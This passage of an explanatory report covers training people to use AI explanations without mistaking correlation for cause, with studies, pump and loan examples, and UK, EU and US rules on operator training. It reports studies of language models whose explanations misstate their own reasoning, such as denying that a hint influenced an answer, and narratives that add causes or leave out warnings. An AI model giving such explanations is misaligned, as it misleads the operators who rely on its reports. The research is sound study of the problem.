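In earlier work by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures were possible. However, they did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 percent of participants in one of these earlier studies followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. The studies are small and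 used students, but together they suggest that training has to include each kind of failure that matters. For a sepsis model, these would include false alarms and missed cases.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This fits his experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students still made each error after practice. It would be too pessimistic as advice to a trainer, because a reduction from 80 to 18 percent is still valuable.

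Too many failures in training could also do harm. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, failures affected people more strongly than reliable performance did. An operator who meets an error in every second practice case might stop using a system that is right 95 percent of the time. A trainer could show frequent errors at first, so that people learn to recognise them, and then move to cases with the real error rate.

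### Learning where a model is weak

Practice can help when a lecture doesn't, because it teaches people to recognise an error when it occurs. A general warning that the system can be wrong applies equally to every case, so it doesn't help an operator decide which ones to check. Knowing the kinds of case in which the model does badly would help her more.

Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of ordinary cases, which make up four fifths of the total, and in 65 percent of unusual ones. An operator working alone is right in 75 percent of both. There are several ways she could use the model:

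| What the operator does | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 65 = 85% |
| Ignores the model in half of all cases, chosen at random | 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 75 = 80% |
| Ignores the model only in unusual cases | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87% |

General scepticism makes the operator's decisions worse, while knowing the system's weak spot improves them. This knowledge raises her accuracy by only two points overall, but by ten in the unusual cases.

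To teach operators where a model tends to make mistakes, a trainer needs past cases with known answers. The trainer can look for groups of cases in which the model often errs and staff do better, choose a few typical examples, and have operators decide on each before seeing the outcome. For the sepsis model, one group would be young patients, whose sepsis it often missed. A nurse who had practised on several such cases would have a reason to keep watching a young patient despite a low score.

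Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, propose designing training by starting with this kind of skill. They had found that child welfare workers in Allegheny County had few or no opportunities to learn about the risk score they used or how to work with it. They propose that trainers and workers first agree on what workers should be able to do, such as identify cases in which the model is less reliable. The next steps are to decide how to measure that skill and then to design exercises for it.

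Kawakami and colleagues sketch two exercises. In one, workers combine their own judgement with the score on real past cases and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the score for a case and find out how close they were. Guessing scores would teach workers to anticipate the model, which is a form of understanding, but they could become excellent at it without making better decisions about children. The researchers present both exercises as early designs and report no test of either.

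### What feedback can't teach

The first exercise depends on what counts as the right answer. The Allegheny workers focused on a child's immediate safety, while the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. Kawakami and colleagues point out that judging workers by the model's target assumes they should learn to act as the system would. A worker who correctly identified an immediate danger could be told she was wrong because the event the model predicts did not happen later.

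In other jobs, the feedback is missing for some decisions. A loan officer eventually learns which of the loans he approved went bad, but he never learns which of the applicants he declined would have repaid. Because he sees only the mistakes he makes by lending, experience may make him too cautious, however many cases he handles. Practice on the bank's past loans has the same gap, because the records don't show whether the applicants the bank turned away would have repaid.

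Treatment decisions are harder still, because each case shows the outcome of only one action. A nurse who gives fluids sees what happens next, but not what would have happened without them. Feedback from past cases can teach her how often sepsis follows an alert, but that feedback alone can't teach her whether her response to the alert prevented anything.

Feedback on predictions could even strengthen a causal misreading. Suppose there are two managers at the first pump plant, where inspections did no harm. One thinks inspections damage pumps, and the other knows that technicians inspect worn pumps more often. Both expect more failures among the inspected pumps, so both get the same feedback, and it confirms what each believes. The manager who blames the inspections would finish the training more confident that he should stop them.

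Practice with a simulator could correct the operator's mistake, because a simulator can show the results of actions that nobody took. The trainer would give him the plant's records and the feature attribution, then let him stop the inspections and count the failures. Failures would stay about the same in a simulation of the first plant but drop in a simulation of the second, where inspections damage the pumps. Since the two plants have the same records, he would still have to find out how technicians choose and inspect pumps to tell which plant is his.

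## What changes when the AI explains itself in words?

The manager who can't tell which pump plant is his might ask a language model why inspected pumps fail more often. The model would probably give him a fluent answer in seconds, whether or not the plant's records show the reason.

Computed attributions, such as those from SHAP, come from a fixed calculation on a model's predictions. SHAP can attribute a large or small part of a prediction to inspection, but it can only use the model's features. A language model writes a rationale piece by piece, adding text that fits what came before. Nothing in that process guarantees that the rationale matches the calculation behind the prediction, and the reasons can come from anything the language model has learned. A written rationale can also state a cause outright, with words such as "because" and "led to", whereas readers of a chart have to infer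 one.

In some systems, a conventional model makes the prediction and a language model turns that model's attributions into prose. In others, a language model both makes and explains the prediction.

### Faithful but wrong, or right but unfaithful

When an AI explains its output in words, an operator can mistake the explanation for a record of how the system reached that output. The operator can also accept the explanation's causal claims about the world as established. These are separate errors, because an explanation can accurately describe how the system reached its output and still be wrong about causes in the world, or the reverse.

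At the first pump plant, inspections do no harm, and the model uses only inspection to predict a 25 percent risk for an inspected pump. Here are two rationales for that prediction:

- "This pump is at high risk because technicians inspected it."
- "This pump is at high risk because it is worn."

The rationale about inspection correctly identifies what the model used, but inspection doesn't cause failures. Wear is the real cause, but the model has no information about it, so the rationale about wear can't be describing what the model used.

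If the manager read about wear and thought the model had detected it, he might overhaul all 100 inspected pumps, although 20 are sound, and ignore the other 100, although 20 are worn. He could also fail to notice when the model stopped working. If technicians began choosing pumps to inspect at random, both groups would fail equally often, but the model would still predict 25 percent for inspected pumps, and the rationale could still list wear as the cause.

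Someone can check whether a rationale is faithful by changing the model's input and seeing whether the prediction changes, but checking the rationale's causal claim requires evidence about pumps.

Dropping the words about the model can turn a true statement into a false one, as with Tom's penthouse. "The model's estimate is high because technicians inspected the pump" is true at this plant, but "the pump is at high risk because technicians inspected it" is not. Researchers make this mistake too. Sarpong and Commey note that published papers have used attributions to claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

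### Turning attributions into prose

Some designers want explanations to contain more causal language. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, contrast descriptions, which list each feature and its contribution to the prediction, with narratives, which connect the features in a story. They prefer narratives because research on reading suggests that people understand stories more easily. One of their rules is that a narrative "should explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms" behind a prediction.

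They measure this partly by counting 19 causal markers, such as "due to" and "as a result". Other things being equal, a text with more markers scores better, and a text with none gets no score because the formula would divide by zero. The rule concerns the causes of the prediction, but the count also includes markers that describe causes in the world. For example, "She may default due to her recent move" scores as well as "her predicted risk rose due to her recent move".

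In *How good is my story?* (2024), Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens told language models to suggest why each feature might have contributed to a prediction. In their example, a football team's fouls lower its chance of an award because people dislike aggressive play. That reason comes from the language model's general knowledge, and the SHAP table contains no evidence for it.

The researchers then reversed the signs in the SHAP tables, so that scoring more goals could appear to hurt a team's chances. Depending on the language model, the narratives gave the original, more plausible sign for 15 to 31 percent of the features. With correct tables, the models got at most about 4 percent of the signs wrong.

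In that test, the changes happened to restore the truth. Similar changes would have been dangerous with the pneumonia model, where a readable rule revealed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. If a language model had reported that asthma raised the risk, doctors would have found that reasonable and might have approved the model.

Similar errors occur without any tampering. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each model received the three features with the largest SHAP values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of a feature's influence correctly 98.6 percent of the time, but GPT-4o mini did so only 71.2 percent of the time.

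In 86 percent of these errors, the narrative presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad decision. In one dataset, for example, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini said it counted against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods".

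Some narratives also added causes. According to the prompt about school students, the predictive model had not used their health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28 percent of its narratives for students in poorer health. In nearly half of its mentions of health, it claimed an effect, for instance that bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". The claim may well be true, but health had no part in the decision, which makes this a real example of the problem with the rationale about wear.

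Better models make fewer of these mistakes, and software can prevent or catch many of the rest. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a system that builds its sentences from Shapley values by fixed rules, without a language model. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a checking program compares each narrative with the SHAP table and sends back any wrong signs, ranks or values for correction. These safeguards help keep the text faithful to the attribution, but they would still pass the sentence that says inspections cause a pump's risk, because inspection is in the table.

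### When the model explains its own answer

When a language model both makes a prediction and explains it, researchers can test the explanation by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers, but the models gave logical-sounding reasons that left out the order. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had affected their answers.

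*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The written steps of a long calculation may therefore deserve more trust than a reason attached to a quick judgement.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two features. Five other language models acted as observers. They saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

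gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the explanations would have eliminated 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information about how a model decides.

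But about 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer who read them predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An operator who relied on the stated principle would have expected it not to swerve. The observers were language models, so the gains may differ for people.

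Results for loans are less encouraging. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small language models predict whether borrowers would repay, and computed SHAP values for those predictions. The models' statements about which features help or hurt often disagreed with the SHAP values. The researchers asked about each feature without reference to a particular borrower, so the models may have described common beliefs about lending instead of their own predictions. A loan officer who asks a general question could get the same kind of answer and mistake it for an explanation of the case in front of him.

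How plausible an explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether it is faithful to the model. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), a language model's explanations for 14 intensive care patients scored 0.67 out of 1 for plausibility but only 0.17 for agreement with the predictive model's SHAP values. Half of the explanations named none of the top SHAP features. The sample is tiny, but a doctor who judged these explanations by how sensible they sounded would have trusted them far too much.

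### How misleading explanations change beliefs

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested misleading explanations on 589 people. Participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a "true" or "false" label, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. A wrong label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a misleading explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

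Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones. This may be partly because honest explanations often confirm what people already think. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected.

Danry and colleagues found that explanations were less convincing when their conclusions didn't follow from their premises, and they recommend teaching people to spot such gaps. That training would help operators see the flaw in "inspected pumps fail more often, so inspections cause failures". It would not help much if the AI falsely added that inspections loosen the seals, because the argument would then make sense, and only someone who knew about the seals could tell that it was wrong.

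GPT-3 is an old model, but the researchers selected its better explanations, and newer models write more fluently. The experiment measured belief in headlines and trivia, not an operator's belief about what would change an outcome.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The participants were high school graduates, with 25 in each group. They saw eight science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answers, and judged whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column in this table is calculated from the reported accuracy.

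| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the full reasoning were equally accurate overall, at 60.4 percent. But people who saw the arguments for and against accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters more when a wrong answer could hurt someone. The groups were small, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

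Experience doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant with a helpful record was more persuasive than one with an unhelpful record, but only when people got feedback on the answers. Operators rarely get feedback on causal claims, so they may never learn which rationales to distrust.

### Requests for advice bring out fewer caveats

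Language models can explain the limits of a correlation very well when asked about those limits. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether they do so when a manager asks for advice. He wrote six scenarios in which a correlation did not justify a causal claim. In one, companies that had adopted AI spent 15 percent less on labour, but they may also have differed from other companies in size and industry.

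Okumura gave four models each scenario ten times with a request to examine the causal relationships academically, and ten times with a request for management advice. An answer counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation, rather than a vague "please consider carefully". In a second round, Okumura replied to each piece of advice with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

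| Model | Cautious when asked to examine causes | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, he asked for a proposal or for help explaining one, and only one answer in 200 was cautious. The wording of the question may explain the difference, but the scenarios also described different data.

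The high scores in the first column are unsurprising, because that request mentioned causal relationships. The useful finding is that the models could identify the problems but usually left them out of their advice. All the prompts were in Japanese and concerned AI in business. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own, but Okumura agreed with 90 percent of the scores in a blind check of 50 answers. Newer models may do better. The study measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether the missing caveats would have changed a manager's mind.

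A model can be too cautious about causal claims. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested whether models reject invalid causal claims and accept valid ones. On questions about observational evidence, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96 percent of the invalid claims but accepted only 40 percent of the valid ones, much like the psychology students who thought a correlation rules out a cause. GPT-5.2 rejected every invalid claim and accepted 90 percent of the valid ones.

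A model that words its caveats perfectly may still be unable to identify what to do instead. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave language models simulated production systems whose output had dropped and let them run up to 15 experiments before recommending a repair. GPT-6 Astra found a good repair and correctly explained the causes in 43 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 96 percent of clearly stated causal questions but succeeded with fewer than 4 percent of the repairs. The researchers assigned causal roles at random, so general knowledge was little help, and models might do better on a familiar machine. Still, a sensible answer to a causal question is weak evidence that the model can find out which action will work.

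### How a model should report a correlation

Banning "because" would not be enough, since other phrases also imply causation. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) treats "lead to" and "contribute to" as causal wording, and "associated with" and "linked with" as correlational. It found causal claims in 31 percent of 81,132 conclusions from observational studies, so language models have plenty of examples to learn from. It also cites evidence that general readers often have trouble distinguishing a softened causal claim, such as "may lead to", from a correlational one. Adding "may" to every sentence would therefore not change what many operators believe.

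A better rationale would name the kind of evidence and say what it can't show. For an inspected pump, the model could write:

"The model estimates a 25 percent chance that this pump will fail within a year. The plant average is 17.5 percent. The estimate is higher because inspected pumps have failed more often in the plant's records. Those records don't show whether inspections cause failures, and technicians may be inspecting worn pumps more often. Keeping a spare ready for this pump makes sense, but the records are not a reason to stop inspections."

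The word "because" is safe here, since it refers to the estimate. The advice also separates keeping a spare ready, which requires only an accurate prediction, from stopping inspections, which would help only if inspections cause failures. If the model refused to recommend anything, the manager would lose a useful prediction. If there were a trial of the inspections, the model should cite the result and could then base a recommendation on it.

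The evidence for this wording is indirect. The note about Tom's salary reduced unjustified recommendations, and showing people arguments on both sides made them accept fewer wrong answers. A direct test would give some operators the rationale above and others the version that blames inspections, then ask both groups what the model used and whether stopping inspections would prevent failures. The test should include the second plant, where inspections do cause damage, to check that the careful wording doesn't make people dismiss a real cause.

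The sentence that gives the AI's explanation should also state the kind of evidence behind it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations with links to sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers, but few people open the links.

### What written explanations can do better

Charts without words also mislead people, because readers supply the missing reasons themselves. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studied people using an AI to help identify fake reviews. When the AI only highlighted predictive words, participants ignored the highlights or invented explanations with no basis in the model. When it described the pattern behind the words, they compared its reasoning with their own and relied on it more selectively. They still tended to accept explanations that fitted what they already thought.

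Systems that explain themselves in writing can also respond to an operator's particular mistake, as Xuan and colleagues showed with a chatbot that disclosed an explanation's limits. A manager who asks "So should we inspect less?" reveals a causal misreading that would have stayed hidden if he had only looked at a bar chart. The system can then correct him and prompt him to explain how his technicians choose which pumps to inspect.

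## What must organisations teach, and how can they check that it was learned?

Regulators now tell organisations to train people who use AI, but their texts devote much more space to automation bias than to causation. The most detailed guidance is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute. The ICO was the country's data protection regulator until September 2026, and the Turing is its national institute for data science and AI. They wrote the guidance to help organisations explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected.

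### What British operators should learn

The ICO's *Task 5* covers training for operators, whom the guidance calls "implementers". The chapter applies when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help. It says organisations should teach the basics of machine learning, the system's strengths and limits, and two opposite biases. Operators may trust the system too much, perhaps because they fear blame after overruling it, or they may ignore useful results because they distrust AI in general. Trainers should avoid describing AI in human terms and explain indicators of uncertainty, such as error bars.

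The ICO also has a checklist for using a result. An implementer should understand the correlations that link a person's data to the prediction, and use her knowledge of the field or the person to judge which ones matter for a meaningful explanation. She should then combine those with what she knows about the person, rather than apply the result uniformly to everyone.

In the case of the loan applicant who moved house a year ago, the officer would learn that recent movers in the bank's records defaulted more often, then consider whether that pattern fits her. He could reasonably give it less weight if she moved to start a better-paid job, and more if she moved because she had lost her job. Used this way, the checklist helps him judge how likely she is to repay.

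### Correlations without causes

The guidance offers some protection against causal misreading. The ICO calls the patterns correlations, and explains that they come from a population and don't describe any one person's actual circumstances. Trainers should also warn implementers not to assume that every cluster of data points means something, and not to overlook social patterns that the statistics leave out. A trainer could use the last warning to introduce confounders. For example, a factory closure might explain why people in one town both moved house and defaulted.

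But the chapter doesn't cover causation, confounders or the effects of actions. The loan officer could complete every step on the checklist and still tell the applicant that staying at her address would make her better able to repay. Some of the wording makes this mistake easier. The ICO uses "outcome determinants" and "determining factors" to mean whatever determined the system's result, but an officer could easily take "outcome" to mean the default itself.

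Judging which correlations matter is the riskiest step because it relies on the operator's own knowledge. That knowledge served the pneumonia project's doctors well but the employment counsellors badly, and the checklist doesn't help operators tell a good reason from a merely plausible one. Before operators act on a factor or advise someone else to, the checklist should also require them to name the action and find evidence from outside the model that it works.

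An operator can also pass a misreading on to the person affected. A loan officer who tells an applicant, "We declined your application partly because you moved recently," may be describing the bank's decision accurately. But if the officer adds that staying at her current address will make her a safer borrower, the applicant might put off moving to a cheaper flat, even though the lower rent could have helped her repay.

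Organisations can still use the guidance as advice, but it may change. Its opening page has carried a notice that it is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO consulted until 29 May on separate draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. That draft covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it is no substitute for the chapter on implementers. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September with the same powers, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, the regulator's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

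### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has binding rules, but the strictest do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the Act's article on AI literacy and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In the Act, a provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
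|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with the present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

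The 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require "a sufficient level of AI literacy", and that wording is still on the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it affects. EU lawmakers explained in the amending regulation that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

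That is a fair point about a small firm that uses AI to draft emails, but it also means that a bank that uses AI to assess loans can satisfy Article 4 with a course from which some of its loan officers learn little. The European Commission set some expectations in its earlier *AI literacy questions and answers*, warning that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions might often be insufficient. But the think tank interface points out in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that the Commission did not prescribe a curriculum, assessment or certificate.

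Article 14 comes closer to the problem of explanations. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of any interpretation tools available
- disregard or override its output
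- intervene in its operation or stop it

A loan officer who reads a SHAP bar as advice on how to prevent a default has not interpreted the output correctly in any ordinary sense. But the article doesn't define correct interpretation or mention causes. It also requires only that the system enable people to interpret the output, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that a manual with a clear definition of SHAP is enough. The experiments on explanations suggest that it isn't, since people often read a chart correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support.

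Article 26 gives the organisation that uses the system its own duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists competence and training separately, so a certificate of attendance would be weak evidence that an overseer is competent. Overseers also need authority and support, because an operator who recognises a causal misreading in a team's plan can't do much about it if her manager expects her to follow the system.

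These rules will have gaps even after they take effect. Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027, keep the same design, and never have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 for that system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For some regulated products, the Commission can also limit Article 14 where other EU law gives equal protection.

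### What US federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) already applies to US federal agencies, and it is the only one of these official texts that explicitly requires assessing operators as well as training them. It is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Agencies must provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" so that operators can interpret an AI system's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it.

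The duty covers high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, access to credit or jobs, or health and safety. A system can still be high-impact if a person makes the final decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed this and the other minimum practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

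Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt from the rule if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must review the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. The rule doesn't cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies. It applies only to the federal government, so private hospitals and the county child welfare offices in Pennsylvania and Colorado don't have to follow it.

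The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics, which suggests that the basic approach has support beyond one party.

"Interpret and act on" describes an operator's job better than "AI literacy" because it includes what the operator does after reading the output. System-specific training also fits the evidence better than a general course. But the memorandum lets each agency decide what the assessment covers. An agency could ask its staff to define automation bias, record that they all passed, and still not know whether any of them would mistake a risk factor for a cause.

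### A test that fits the evidence

The following design is an inference from the experiments on explanations, warnings and causal reasoning. It is not an established standard, and researchers would need to test it before an organisation used it to decide who may operate a system.

Each test item shows an explanation with a short account of where the data came from, and asks four questions. For example, one item could use the plant where inspected pumps fail more often than others. The table gives the right answers for two versions of this item. Both versions have the same chart and failure rates, and differ only in one sentence about how the plant chose which pumps to inspect.

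| Question | Technicians chose the pumps | A coin toss chose the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model use? | Whether technicians had inspected the pump | Whether technicians had inspected the pump |
| What do the data show? | Inspected pumps failed more often | Inspected pumps failed more often |
| What would happen to the number of failures if the plant stopped these inspections? | Cannot tell | It would probably fall |
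| What further evidence would settle it? | A trial that assigns inspections at random | The trial already answers the question for pumps like these |

To get both versions right, an operator has to notice how the data arose and understand why that matters, which she can't do by memorising a rule about the chart. If she says that the model used inspections and that inspected pumps failed more often, but expects failures to fall in both versions, she has read the explanation correctly but mistaken correlation for causation. The question about further evidence helps to show whether she understands her answer or has only learned that "cannot tell" is often right.

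The test should ask about the action before it asks what the model used, and should not let people go back and change their first answer. Asking what the model used reminds people that the model and the world are different things, which operators are not reminded of at work.

Test items also need careful wording. A nurse may know of a clinical trial that the item doesn't mention, which would make "cannot tell" the wrong answer for her. The question could ask what the information on the page supports, or the item could use an invented treatment. Before an item is used, at least two people should agree on its answer, one who knows the work and one who knows causal inference.

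Both halves of the test also need realistic examples. If the answer is always "cannot tell" for charts about ice cream and shark attacks, and every supported claim comes from a medical trial, operators can answer from the topic alone. The supported claims should include effects that operators would not have guessed, so that general knowledge isn't enough.

### Two scores instead of one

Suppose the test has ten items in which "cannot tell" is the right answer about the action, and ten in which the evidence supports a causal claim. Here is how four operators might score on the question about the action:

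| Operator | "Cannot tell" items right | Supported causal claims right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "cannot tell" | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Treats every correlation as a cause | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Gets half of each kind right | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Usually tells the two kinds apart | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A total score of 10 out of 20 doesn't show which kind of mistake an operator makes. An operator who always doubts that a correlation is causal would keep inspections that damage pumps, while one who treats every correlation as a cause would stop inspections that do no harm and might be useful. They need opposite kinds of help, and more warnings about correlation would not help the operator who already doubts too much.

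The total could also hide the effect of a bad course. An operator might believe every causal claim before the course and doubt every one after it. Her total would stay at 10, so the course would seem to have had no effect, although she would now be making the opposite mistake, like the psychology students who ruled out any causal link. If the test had only "cannot tell" items, her score would rise from 0 to 10 and the course would look like a complete success.

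A trainer who wants a single number can subtract one rate from another:

*D* = share of "cannot tell" answers where that is right − share of "cannot tell" answers where it is wrong

An operator who always doubts scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one who never doubts scores 0 − 0 = 0. The operator with 8 and 8 scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if both her mistakes on the supported claims were "cannot tell". This difference measures how well someone distinguishes the two kinds of item, but the trainer still needs the separate scores to know what to teach next.

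A few extra items in which a good trial found no effect would also be useful. Operators can confuse "it would make no difference", which is a conclusion from evidence, with "cannot tell", which means that the evidence is missing.

A twenty-item test is better for judging a course than for judging one person. Suppose the pass mark is 8 out of 10 on each half. An operator who would get 70 percent of such items right in the long run has about a 15 percent chance of passing, and one who would get 90 percent right has about a 14 percent chance of failing. An organisation needs more items or a second attempt to make decisions about individuals. If most operators get the same item wrong, the organisation should also check the display, because a misleading heading such as "protective" may be the problem.

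### New cases and a delay

The test should use new cases, because operators may remember the answers to the ones they practised on. New cases can also show how far operators can apply what they learned. Some items could use familiar features, others a feature that the course never covered, and others a different type of chart. The Explanation Navigator experiment did not test people on a different type of chart.

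A test at the end of a course mostly measures what people remember that day, but operators need the skill months later. In the Spanish schools, only about half of the training's effect lasted six months, so an immediate test alone would have overstated the benefit. An organisation could test people at the end of the course and again three months later. The right interval isn't known, but it should probably be shorter for operators who seldom use the system.

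The later test needs different items, which could be easier. A trainer can write two sets, give half the operators set A on the day of training and set B later, and reverse the order for the rest. Any difference in difficulty then affects both test dates equally.

### A comparison group

Operators can improve for reasons unrelated to the course. They gain experience, colleagues give them advice, the supplier improves the display, and taking a test once is practice for taking it again. Suppose trained operators go from 4 to 7 right out of 10 on the "cannot tell" items, while untrained operators go from 4 to 6 over the same period. The course accounts for about 1 of the 3 points that the trained operators gained.

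An organisation can compare trained and untrained operators without depriving anyone of training. It can choose half of its operators at random to take the course this quarter, test everyone at the end of the quarter, and then train the rest. The trials of AI-trained physicians did not include this comparison.

People who work together will talk about what they learned, so it may be better to train whole teams at a time. But a handful of teams can differ by chance, even if each team has many people. It is also useful to give the waiting group a general AI course of the same length for comparison. If both groups improve equally, the lessons on causes added nothing.

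### Decisions at work

An operator can pass the test and still act on a correlation as if it were a cause, especially on a busy shift when nothing prompts her to check for that mistake. The organisation therefore needs to review how operators handle real cases.

To check what operators learned, an organisation should review decisions that depend on causes, not just on accurate predictions. Examples are the advice a loan officer gives to applicants, the treatment a nurse proposes after an alert, or a manager's change to the inspection schedule. A reviewer can check whether the operator had evidence that the action works, or only a feature on a chart. The reviewer shouldn't know which operators have had the training.

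Results alone are a poor basis for this review, because a patient may recover after a useless treatment or get worse after a good one. It is fairer to judge whether the evidence available at the time supported the action. Reviewers should also count the well-supported actions that operators failed to take, because training that only made operators hesitant would otherwise look like a success.

Ordinary case notes may be too ambiguous for this review. The organisation could add two short questions to its form: "What action are you proposing?" and "What evidence is there that it will work?" These questions would probably make some operators think harder even without training, so the waiting group should use the same form to ensure that the comparison measures only the effect of the course. If the waiting group improves just as much, the form may be a cheaper remedy than the course.
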